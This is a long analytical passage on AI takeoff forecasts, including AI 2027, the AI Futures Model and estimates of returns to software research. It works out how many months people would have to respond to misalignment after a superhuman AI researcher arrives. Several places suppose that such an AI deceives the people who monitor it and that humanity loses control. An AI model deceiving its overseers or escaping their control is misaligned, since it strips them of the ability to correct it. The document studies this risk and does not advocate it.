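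A result from a small model may not hold for a large one, and Whitfill and Wu include this in their model. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand experiments with the chips that one full-size experiment would have needed. The effect of a chip shortage on takeoff depends on whether AI would be better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests. If it would, progress wouldn't stop even under the −0.10 estimate, because the number of useful experiments could grow without more chips.

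Given the two replies, a hard stop at the SAR level is unlikely. The replies offer much weaker support for the multipliers of 250 and 2,000, because those depend on gains in research taste that nobody has observed.

### Experiments outside the data centre

An AI company can't learn some things by training another model. Newman gives the example of Waymo, whose self-driving cars date back about 20 years and have improved mainly through testing on real roads. When Waymo rented a car park beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle cars started honking at one another in the middle of the night. The developers discovered the problem only when many cars used the car park at once.

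AI 2027 leaves almost no time for such lessons. Its AI has to surpass biologists with little help from them, and surpass business strategists with little chance to run a business. Choosing better experiments to run on a company's own chips doesn't solve this problem, because the missing information has to come from elsewhere. Newman thinks the scenario depends on simulated tests working extremely well.

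The need for outside experience would mainly delay the last stage, from SIAR to ASI, since the earlier stages concern AI research itself. If that stage took two years instead of two months, the window would grow from 5.5 months to about 28. People could use the extra time only if they still had control after the SIAR arrived, and they might not, because an AI doesn't have to be superhuman at biology to deceive its company.

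### FutureSearch's longer stages

The FutureSearch forecasters expected the first two stages to take longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. FutureSearch's median for the stage from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was 6.6 months, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 3.6 months. Its median for the stage from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) was one year, with a range from about five weeks to 25 months.

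Their median for the human-only time from SAR to SIAR was 11.5 years, well below Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, so they did not expect the research itself to be harder. If that work takes a year with AI, and AI's multiplier on research speed still rises tenfold during the stage, the stage-time formula gives a starting multiplier of about 4.5 instead of 25. This is only a rough inference, because it combines the medians of separate forecasts from three people.

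Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, say that slow experiments are a significant bottleneck, since real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years to produce results. They also doubt that many companies will devote most of their resources to AI for internal use when they could be earning revenue from customers, and they expect governments to step in earlier if progress takes longer.

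FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (October 2025) examined whether the leading companies were concentrating on speeding up research. It found that Anthropic was heavily focused on this, while OpenAI had shifted strongly towards consumer products. It added that if Anthropic were in the lead, it would probably slow down because of its safety policy. FutureSearch called all this "light" evidence for a slower takeoff.

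A year later, that evidence looks even weaker. OpenAI has reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research computing power that goes to coding agents, so selling to consumers has not kept it from automating research. A company that intends to slow down can also change its policy, because the policy is voluntary. Commercial priorities could still delay a superhuman coder, but they are less likely to matter after a superhuman AI researcher arrives, when moving chips from customers to research would be more useful than ever.

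Government intervention is a different kind of delay because it is one way people might respond to misalignment. Counting it as a reason for a longer response window would assume that the response had already succeeded.

### How many months a bottleneck would add

The effect of a computing shortage on the time available to respond to misalignment depends on whether the shortage slows research by the same factor at every stage or limits its top speed.

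Suppose first that a tenfold cut in computing power leaves research at 20% of its normal speed, instead of the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed. One of the answers in their small Slack poll was 20%, so this guess is not extreme. The same extrapolation leaves research at 9% of its normal speed with a thirtieth of the computing power, so a workforce 30 times as fast makes research only 2.8 times faster instead of 7. The SAR's multiplier then falls from 25 to about 10. If the SIAR's is still ten times as high, at 100, the stage from SAR to SIAR takes 19 × (1/10 − 1/100) / ln 10 = 0.74 years, or about 9 months instead of 3.6. The whole window grows to about 14 months.

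Their other estimate for the SAR comes from interviews, does not depend on the 40% figure, and would still be 24. Anyone who prefers 10 has to assume that the interviewees overlooked the shortage. Lifland would raise the multiplier of 7 to about 10 because AI can work around the clock, though Kokotajlo would not. The higher multiplier would shorten the window to about 4 months.

If AI speeds up research 25-fold when the SAR arrives, as in the original forecast, but the multiplier never rises further, the 114 human-only years from SAR to ASI take more than four and a half calendar years. The table compares this with other limits and with the FutureSearch forecast. FutureSearch did not estimate the last stage, so its row keeps the human-only time of 95 years and the lower multipliers.

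| Assumption | SAR to SIAR, months | SIAR to ASI, months | Response window, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| A tenth of the computing power leaves 20% of the speed | 8.9 | 4.8 | 14 |
| One year from SAR to SIAR | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Multiplier never above 250 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 8 |
| Multiplier never above 100 | 3.9 | 11 | 15 |
| Multiplier never above 25 | 9.1 | 46 | 55 |

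The 55-month figure is probably too high, because a company would add chips over such a long period. If it tripled its computing power every year and the limit rose in proportion, the window would last about 20 months, and the SIAR would arrive in less than seven.

Even without new chips, 46 of the 55 months come after the SIAR. This matters because Kokotajlo and Lifland define an SIAR by its skill at research tasks, not by how much progress it makes with available chips. An SIAR that had to wait for its experiments would be just as good at deceiving the people who monitor it. If people lose control when a company starts using such a system, as they may in AI 2027, they have only the first 9 months to act under a limit of 25.

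## Whether each software improvement makes the next one faster

After a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives, the AI doing the research keeps improving, but the research also keeps getting harder. If the AI improves faster than the research gets harder, each improvement takes less time than the last. Otherwise progress slows, even if the company has all the chips it needs for experiments. Researchers compare the two effects with a number called r, the returns to software research.

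### Why 1 is the dividing line

r is the number of times software performance doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose a company has done 15 units of research so far and r is 1. Its software gets twice as good after another 15 units, and twice as good again after 30 more. By then the AI works twice as fast, so the 30 units take exactly as long as the 15 did.

If r is 2, total research has to grow by 41% for each doubling of performance. Each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but the AI works twice as fast, so it takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling. Each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before, so it takes twice as long even though the AI works twice as fast.

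In general, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Dividing by 2 for the faster AI gives b, the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before:

b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, b is below 1 and progress accelerates.

The formula assumes that AI does all the research. If people still did part of it, better software would speed up only the AI's part. The formula also assumes that the company's fixed stock of chips does twice as much research when the software is twice as good, which would not hold if there were too few chips for experiments. Finally, it assumes that r stays the same throughout.

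### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses r to simulate progress at a company whose AI does all of its research. The simulation starts with an AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. This AI is slightly weaker than a SAR, because a SAR's copies all match the company's best researcher.

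They estimate that AI software has recently doubled in performance every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI. They expect the new AI to make software research 8 times faster at first, with a range of 2 to 32, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. The simulation calculates the length of the next doubling from r, lowers r a little and repeats. r reaches zero when the software can't improve any further, which they estimate would take 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. That range is based on a good deal of guesswork about how efficiently any machine could learn.

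The model also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. At the median parameter values, doubling the AI workforce makes research only 1.23 times as fast, so software performance has to double more than three times before the uplift, or progress multiplier, doubles once. The formula for b still holds if b compares successive doublings of uplift, as it does from here on.

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting both chips and software. By that measure, GPT-2 and ChatGPT were three years apart.

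| Progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They warn readers to trust at most one significant figure.

They roughly estimate that AI 2027 fits ten years of progress into the 13 months before superintelligence (ASI), and their model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that. They therefore think a slower takeoff than AI 2027's is much more likely than a faster one. Their simulation leaves out pauses to understand new systems or check their safety, so the takeoff would take longer than it predicts if the company stopped to investigate signs of misalignment.

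The time needed to train each new model could be an obstacle. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that training runs can take three months or more, which is longer than any of AI 2027's doublings of uplift after a SAR. When Davidson and Houlden assumed that the company uses part of each software gain to shorten its training runs, none of the probabilities changed by more than two percentage points. This result depends on the company being able to keep shortening its runs, and nobody knows how short they could get.

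### How they arrive at 1.2

r depends on how quickly software has improved compared with how quickly research effort has grown. Davidson and Houlden start with computer vision, where the data is best. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. They then adjust this figure for the ways in which a company with fully automated research would differ:

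| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after its main training run | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains by moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The final result is close to the starting figure only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The first adjustment doubles r because Davidson and Houlden think using a twofold gain in training efficiency to build a more capable model is worth two doublings of the workforce. The evidence for this is weak, with small machine-learning experiments suggesting 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggesting 2.5. Using 1.7 and keeping the other adjustments in proportion gives an r of 1.0, at which progress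 hardly accelerates, while using 2.5 gives 1.5, at which it accelerates noticeably.

The adjustment for hardware draws on two estimates of how fast training has become more efficient. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months when performance was held fixed. Davidson and Houlden use the slower pace because researchers with a fixed stock of chips can't keep discovering methods that work only with more chips.

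Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. With the median values, r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily towards zero, so the acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to the limit, when r drops below 1.

### Why AI 2027 implies a higher number

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that AI 2027's takeoff forecast implies an r of about 4, meaning that uplift doubles about four times for each doubling of total research. In their central case, total research grows from 10 human-only years to 15 between an AI that matches the company's median researcher and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), while uplift grows fivefold. That is 2.3 doublings of uplift for 0.58 doublings of research, a ratio of about 4.

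Kokotajlo and Lifland defend a high value of r by arguing that efficiency trends miss new capabilities. Researchers usually ask how much less computing power a 2025 method needs to match a 2015 AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also ask how much more computing power a 2015 method would need to match a 2025 AI. The second answer could be far larger, because the old method might never get there. They compare this to Magnus Carlsen, who they say could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles r to account for capabilities, but they think this adjustment is much too small.

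This is a good reason to suspect that efficiency trends understate progress, but it doesn't show by how much. If the old method could never match the new one, the improvement measured this way is infinite, yet research still speeds up by a finite amount. To calculate the length of the next doubling, we need to know how much more research the new AI can do. Davidson and Houlden try to estimate this by converting better capabilities into extra copies.

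The r value of 4 depends on Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that humans alone would take 5 years to get from the median-level AI to a SAR, so it doesn't come from measuring capabilities either. Their range for that guess is 1 to 25 years. If the uplift still grows fivefold, 1 year implies an r of 17 and 25 years implies an r of 1.3. They acknowledge that an r of 2, Davidson's best guess in 2022, is within their uncertainty.

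Their forecast also moves closer to Davidson and Houlden's estimate as takeoff proceeds. From a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), total research rises from 15 human-only years to 34 while the uplift grows tenfold, which gives an r of 2.8. From SIAR to ASI, total research rises to 129 years while the uplift grows eightfold, which gives an r of 1.6. Comparing an r of 4 with an r of 1.2 therefore exaggerates the disagreement about the months after a SAR.

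The AI Futures Project has since moved further away from efficiency trends. Its December 2025 model estimates how quickly AI's research taste improves, because the group expects better taste to drive most of any acceleration. In this model too, progress accelerates without more chips only if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

### Later estimates

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* relies on their work and calculates that, with r at these levels and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. That calculation starts from today's pace, so it can't be compared directly with the months after a SAR in AI 2027, when research is already going 25 times faster. A 2024 study of chess programs by Ege Erdil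 and colleagues found an r below 1, at 0.83.

The newest estimate, from October 2026, separates two kinds of improvement that r usually combines. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI points out that the usual models treat many weak researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. Taken literally, these models imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

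Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Capability is the share AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work each chip can do. Each has its own version of r, and both values have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves quickly, the work left to people limits progress. If only capability improves quickly, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

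The estimate for capability is 3.45, well above 1, but for efficiency it is only 1.07. Tadepalli gets the lower figure by estimating that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grows 2.4-fold. But estimates of the efficiency trend vary widely, and the paper uses a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

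This weakens Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument but does not refute it, because rapid gains in capability could not make up for an efficiency value below 1, but the true value may be higher than estimated. Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency, but mostly measures the fall in resources needed to reach a fixed test score. If AI has also become much better at tasks it could already do, the true efficiency value is higher than 1.07. The model also includes some human-only tasks at every stage, whereas a SAR by definition leaves none, so the efficiency value is the more relevant of the two after a SAR.

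### From r to months

AI 2027's multiplier on research speed rises from 25 with a SAR to 2,000 with ASI, an 80-fold increase, or about 6.3 doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland's inputs imply that the first doubling takes about two months. Going from SAR to SIAR would take humans alone 19 years and includes 3.3 doublings, so each doubling requires 5.7 years of human work. During the first doubling, AI does that work at 25 to 50 times human speed.

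If each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before, the whole response window is

2 months × (1 − b^6.3) / (1 − b)

or 12.6 months when b is exactly 1. The table gives the results for several values of r. It is an illustration, not a forecast, since it ignores growth in computing power and any limit to how good software can get.

| r | b | SAR to SIAR, months | SIAR to ASI, months | Response window, months |
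|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 12.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 21.0 |

The 5.5 months reconstructed from AI 2027's takeoff forecast correspond to a constant r of about 2.5, which is consistent with r falling from 2.8 to 1.6 during those stages. Replacing 2.5 with Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 adds four months to the time available to respond. An r of 4 would give 4.7 months.

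Most of the time gained from a lower r comes after the SIAR. Lowering r from 2 to 0.8 adds 15 months, but only three and a half of them come before the SIAR. If people lose control when a company starts using an SIAR, the window to respond is about five to eight months for every value of r in the table.

The table probably understates the effect of a low r, because the first doubling would take longer too. With an r of 1, the uplift doubles only when total research doubles. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case, 15 human-only years of research precede the SAR, so the first doubling would need another 15 and take five months instead of two. Recalculating the first doubling for each value of r gives a window of about 6 months at r = 2, 19 months at 1.2, 32 months at 1 and six years at 0.8. These estimates depend on the 15-year figure, which is a rough guess.

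### Why the uncertainty mostly adds long windows

A high r can't shorten the window much. The AI is only twice as fast during each doubling as it was during the one before, so b can't fall below one half, however little extra research each doubling needs. If the first doubling takes two months, the window can't be shorter than about four months. But a low r can lengthen the window without limit, because each doubling takes longer than the last. Starting from an r of 1, a rise to 1.4 shortens the window by less than 5 months, while a fall to 0.6 lengthens it by 47 months.

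The next table applies the same calculation to the published estimates. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, while Davidson and Houlden's is the range they chose for their simulation.

| Estimate | r (range) | Window at the central value | Window across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 6 months | 5 to 11 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 9 months | 6 to 28 months |
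| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 9.5 months | 5 months to 65 years |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 11 months | 5 months to 26 years |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 19 months | 10 months to 9 years |

Four of the five central values give a window of 6 to 11 months. If the first doubling stays at two months, the median r gives the median window, however wide the range around r. More uncertainty about r therefore mostly adds very long windows without changing the median. The windows of decades represent cases in which better software alone doesn't produce a fast takeoff and the speed of progress depends on the supply of chips. Their lengths aren't realistic, because a company would buy more chips long before then.

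Outsiders would find it hard to tell which case they were in. The best evidence would be the length of successive doublings, but the first takes two months whatever r is, so they would have to wait for the second to finish. At r = 2, the second doubling ends after 3.4 months, more than half of the six-month window. At r = 0.8, it ends after 4.4 months, with more than 16 months left. An earlier answer would have to come from the companies' own records. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments consider requiring standard reports on automated research. It also says that a better estimate of r needs data on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

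## The authors' rebuilt model of December 2025 and its 2026 revision

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project re-estimated whether software progress would keep accelerating. Its new AI Futures Model replaced the timelines and takeoff forecasts behind AI 2027. With Lifland's inputs, the model predicted that the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive three to five years later than those forecasts had, and that the typical takeoff would be slower. Eleven months later, the group said that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

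### One model in three stages

The first stage of the AI Futures Model ends with an automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The forecasters extend METR's trend in time horizons to the task length they think an AC must handle. They then adjust the trend because growth in chips and staff may slow, AI helps with research, and each doubling of the horizon may come more easily than the last.

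The second stage runs from AC to SAR. By then AI can write all the code, so only its research taste still has to improve. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly.

The third stage goes from SAR to superintelligence (ASI). In some runs of the model, it takes a few months. In others, software progress stalls and the company needs more chips to go further. Better coding helps less and less at this stage because the company has limited computing power for experiments.

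Unlike the old takeoff forecast, the new model treats computing power for experiments as a separate input and lets that supply grow. Some of the model's inputs come from data, but the AI Futures Project says the rest are intuitive guesses.

The group also made the SAR milestone easier to reach by dropping the 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers. A SAR now only has to be as useful as a research staff in which everyone is as good as the best person. Such a system could arrive earlier on the way to ASI, so a response window that starts with it looks longer even if AI progresses as before.

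Another new milestone, between SAR and ASI, is the top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group calls its conversion from skill at AI research to general skill "very rough", so the end of the response window is less certain than its start.

### Where the five extra years came from

With Lifland's central inputs, the old time-horizon method gave an SC in January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project explains the difference from the January 2027 date, because the new model's central case is superexponential too:

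| Change | Approximate delay to the SC |
|---|---|
| New values for various inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| AI speeds up research less before the SC | 2 years |
| The leading company's chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |

More than half of the first year comes from the observation that the horizon at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected. The two years in the second row come partly from diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research and then stopped improving, software would have kept improving twice as fast forever. In the new model, each further gain is harder to find. The new model also assumes that AI helps less on the way to an SC. Half of that reduction comes from correcting the bug that titotal's critique revealed, and the other half from correcting an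 overoptimistic choice of method.

Hardly any of the five years falls inside the response window. The model doesn't use time horizons after an AC arrives, and AI's help before an SC changes only the SC's arrival date. The old takeoff forecast already included diminishing returns. Slower growth in chips continues after a SAR, but the old forecast included no growth in chips, so the new model's takeoff is faster in that respect.

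Lifland's own forecast changed less than the model's. In April 2025 he expected an SC in 2030. In December his median for an AC was mid-2032, a year and a half later than the model's result with his inputs, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. The model also conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that an AC could not be more than five years away, and he decided that his intuition was probably wrong.

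### A slower takeoff in the median run

The AI Futures Project puts b, the ratio between successive doubling times of uplift, at about 0.7 in AI 2027's takeoff forecast, though b rose from 0.64 to 0.78 during the takeoff.

In the new model, the median b is 1.2 if research taste is the only thing that improves. The group calculates it from two numbers. One, 0.315, describes how quickly good ideas get harder to find as software improves, and the other, 0.248, how quickly AI's research taste improves:

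b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.2

Most of the change from 0.7 comes from a lower estimate of how fast research taste improves. The group based the new estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on various other measures. This is better evidence than the guess about human-only years that the old forecast used to derive r, but nobody knows whether research taste will follow the same pattern.

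If the first doubling takes two months, the fixed-hardware formula gives a response window of about 22 months when b is 1.2. The first 8 months lead to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and the other 14 to ASI. With the old b of 0.7, the window is 6 months.

The model's runs vary widely around the median. In 38% of them, b is below 1, which gives a window of less than about 13 months on fixed hardware. In 17%, b is below 0.7 and the window is less than 6 months. Hardware would not stay fixed over a 22-month window, because a company would buy more chips. If it tripled its computing power every year and research sped up in proportion, the 22-month window would shrink to 12 months and the 6-month window to 5. This would remove more than half of the time that the lower estimate of research taste seems to add.

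This growth in chips is why the group describes the new model as less "binary" than the old one. When software alone can't produce a fast takeoff, more chips keep progress going, so very slow takeoffs are less likely. Very fast ones are less likely too, because of the higher b. The model still gives a 38% chance that ASI follows an SC at least as quickly as in the old model's median, which was about a year. (It is a coincidence that 38% of runs also have a b below 1.)

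Lifland's odds for the whole takeoff, from AC to ASI, are somewhat lower at the fast end because an AC is easier to build than an SC, so more work remains after it. With his inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that takeoff takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. He raised his own odds to 30% and 60%, leaving a 40% chance of a takeoff longer than three years, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will help make chips, and because a company with almost unlimited AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment, but he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines and wanted to look more closely at steps that must happen in sequence, however many chips a company has.

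### April and August: new ways to estimate the start

The forecasters began moving their dates earlier again within months. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) relied less on time horizons in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because nobody could say what horizon an AC needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate when an AC will arrive. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, uses how much AI speeds up programmers.

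A simplified version of the second method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an AC would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so an AC would arrive around May 2028.

The forecast date for an AC depends heavily on how one reads the uplift studies. If AI made coding only 1.2 times as fast, as in the higher of the two results from METR's second trial, an AC arrives a year later, around May 2029. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, as the forecasters infer from Anthropic's staff surveys after correcting for an unusually strong model, an AC arrives around November 2027.

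Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him more confident. But the same person had guessed the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

Two changes in August directly affect the response window. First, the model now includes the time needed to train each new AI, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. If each training run took three months, for example, a 5.5-month window would be too short for two in a row.

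The second change works in the opposite direction. Lifland concluded from P-Zero Research's unpublished tests of AI's research taste that taste was improving faster than he had thought. He raised his estimate of how quickly AI climbs through the human range of research taste from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of how much more valuable the best researcher's choice of experiments is than the median researcher's from 3.7 times to 4. For these two inputs, Kokotajlo already used 3 and 4, and Halstead chose 2.69 and 4.35. The AI Futures Project says in a reply on its blog that the first input is the main reason Kokotajlo and Lifland expect different takeoff speeds.

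The next table is a rough reconstruction that converts those inputs into months. It assumes that the 0.248 in the formula for b rises in proportion to the first input and to the logarithm of the second, and that nothing else has changed since December. It keeps the first doubling at two months and leaves out training time.

| Source of the inputs | b | Window with fixed chips, months | Window if chips triple every year, months |
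|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's takeoff forecast | 0.7 | 6 | 5 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 0.89 | 10 | 7 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 0.92 | 10 | 7 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 1.07 | 15 | 9 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | 1.2 | 22 | 12 |

Lifland's small revisions shorten the window with fixed chips by about seven months. With Kokotajlo's inputs, research taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate, and the window is only a few months longer than in the forecast the new model replaced. The December model's 22-month window is therefore sensitive to its inputs. However, the first doubling may take longer than two months, because that figure is based on AI 2027's stronger version of a SAR.

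Lifland and colleagues also clarified in August that their forecasts assume companies go as fast as technically feasible. They had claimed to allow for deliberate slowdowns but had barely thought about them, and some had assumed there would be none. This assumption suits an estimate of the time available to respond to misalignment, which should not count a deliberate pause as extra time.

### From slower than the scenario to faster

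Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project have also compared events with the scenario itself. In August, they estimated that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. AI's contribution to research was much further behind than most other measures, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027. Slowing the story's last months by the same factor would lengthen its response window from four months to a little over five.

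In November, METR's assessment of research at Anthropic gave new evidence that AI progress had sped up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They measured progress with an internal index that combines many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

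Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use that figure to calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of AI 2027. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the group's most aggressive, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

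They then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
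| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The last date is the earliest because in the runs that fit, AI has usually already made more progress in research taste. In the median run, its taste had matched that of the company's median researcher by September 2026. These runs also include further acceleration from automation, which the simple extrapolations leave out. When the forecasters kept only the runs in which AI also made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, the date moved later because growth is slower in those runs.

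All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of a TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland as very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

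### How much the new evidence supports

The 1.9-fold acceleration is uncertain. 凤凰网 gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, its own effect over that range could be between 1.1 and 2.5, and the low end would mean that almost nothing has changed since 2025.

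METR also concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training could not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers growth in the computing power used for *experiments* a likely cause. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them on reflection. If more experiments explain much of the acceleration, it is weaker evidence that AI is improving itself.

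A rough check supports some of that doubt. Lifland and colleagues stress that making all AI progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If half of progress comes from algorithms, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast to produce that overall speedup. If salaries are also a fixed third of the cost of research, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI would have to make research staff about 14 times as productive. In April, Anthropic's staff claimed a fourfold gain in productivity, which was probably an exaggeration. Either labour matters more than its share of the budget suggests, AI improved a great deal in six months, or AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR guessed.

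Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give AI, which is messier than benchmark tasks. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so his evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's. It is a good reason to expect a SAR later than test scores suggest, because a SAR must also do the messy parts of research, but it doesn't help much in predicting how quickly ASI would follow.

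Zvi thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but METR's result did not surprise him. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same trend for months. He adds that someone looking only at released models can still argue that progress has not sped up, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data includes models Anthropic uses internally.

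The most important objection for the response window concerns its last part, the step from a SAR to a TED-AI. Tadepalli points out that METR's study of the automation of AI research provides no evidence about how quickly this step would happen. People who expect slow progress usually think it depends on things outside the AI company, such as collecting data in other fields, and nothing METR found at Anthropic should change their minds. The AI Futures Model treats the step as one more milestone in AI research, using the conversion that its authors call very rough.

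### Whether an early start means a fast takeoff

In the AI Futures Model, runs with an early SC also tend to have a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project found that 35% of the runs in which the SC arrives in 2027 have a b below AI 2027's, compared with 17% of all runs. On fixed hardware, the chance of a response window shorter than six months would therefore be about one in three if the SC arrives in 2027, compared with about one in six overall.

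This is because some inputs make AI more helpful to researchers both before and after the SC, and because the forecasters assumed that if AI improves quickly at coding, it is more likely to improve quickly at research taste. That assumption is plausible, but the model can't provide evidence for it.

The evidence from November could therefore mean that the response window is shorter as well as earlier. How much shorter depends on why the model was wrong. If it underestimated how fast research taste improves, b is lower than the forecasters thought and the window is shorter. If it underestimated only how much automated coding helps, the SAR arrives earlier but the months after it may not change. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the inputs and the model itself but reached no firm conclusion.

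Their new odds imply a substantial chance of a rapid takeoff. No SAR existed when they published on 10 November 2026, and a TED-AI could do everything a SAR does. If a TED-AI arrives before 2028, both milestones will therefore fall within less than 14 months. A forecaster who gives a TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 must give at least a 50% chance to a gap that short. ASI would come some time later, but people may have lost control by then.

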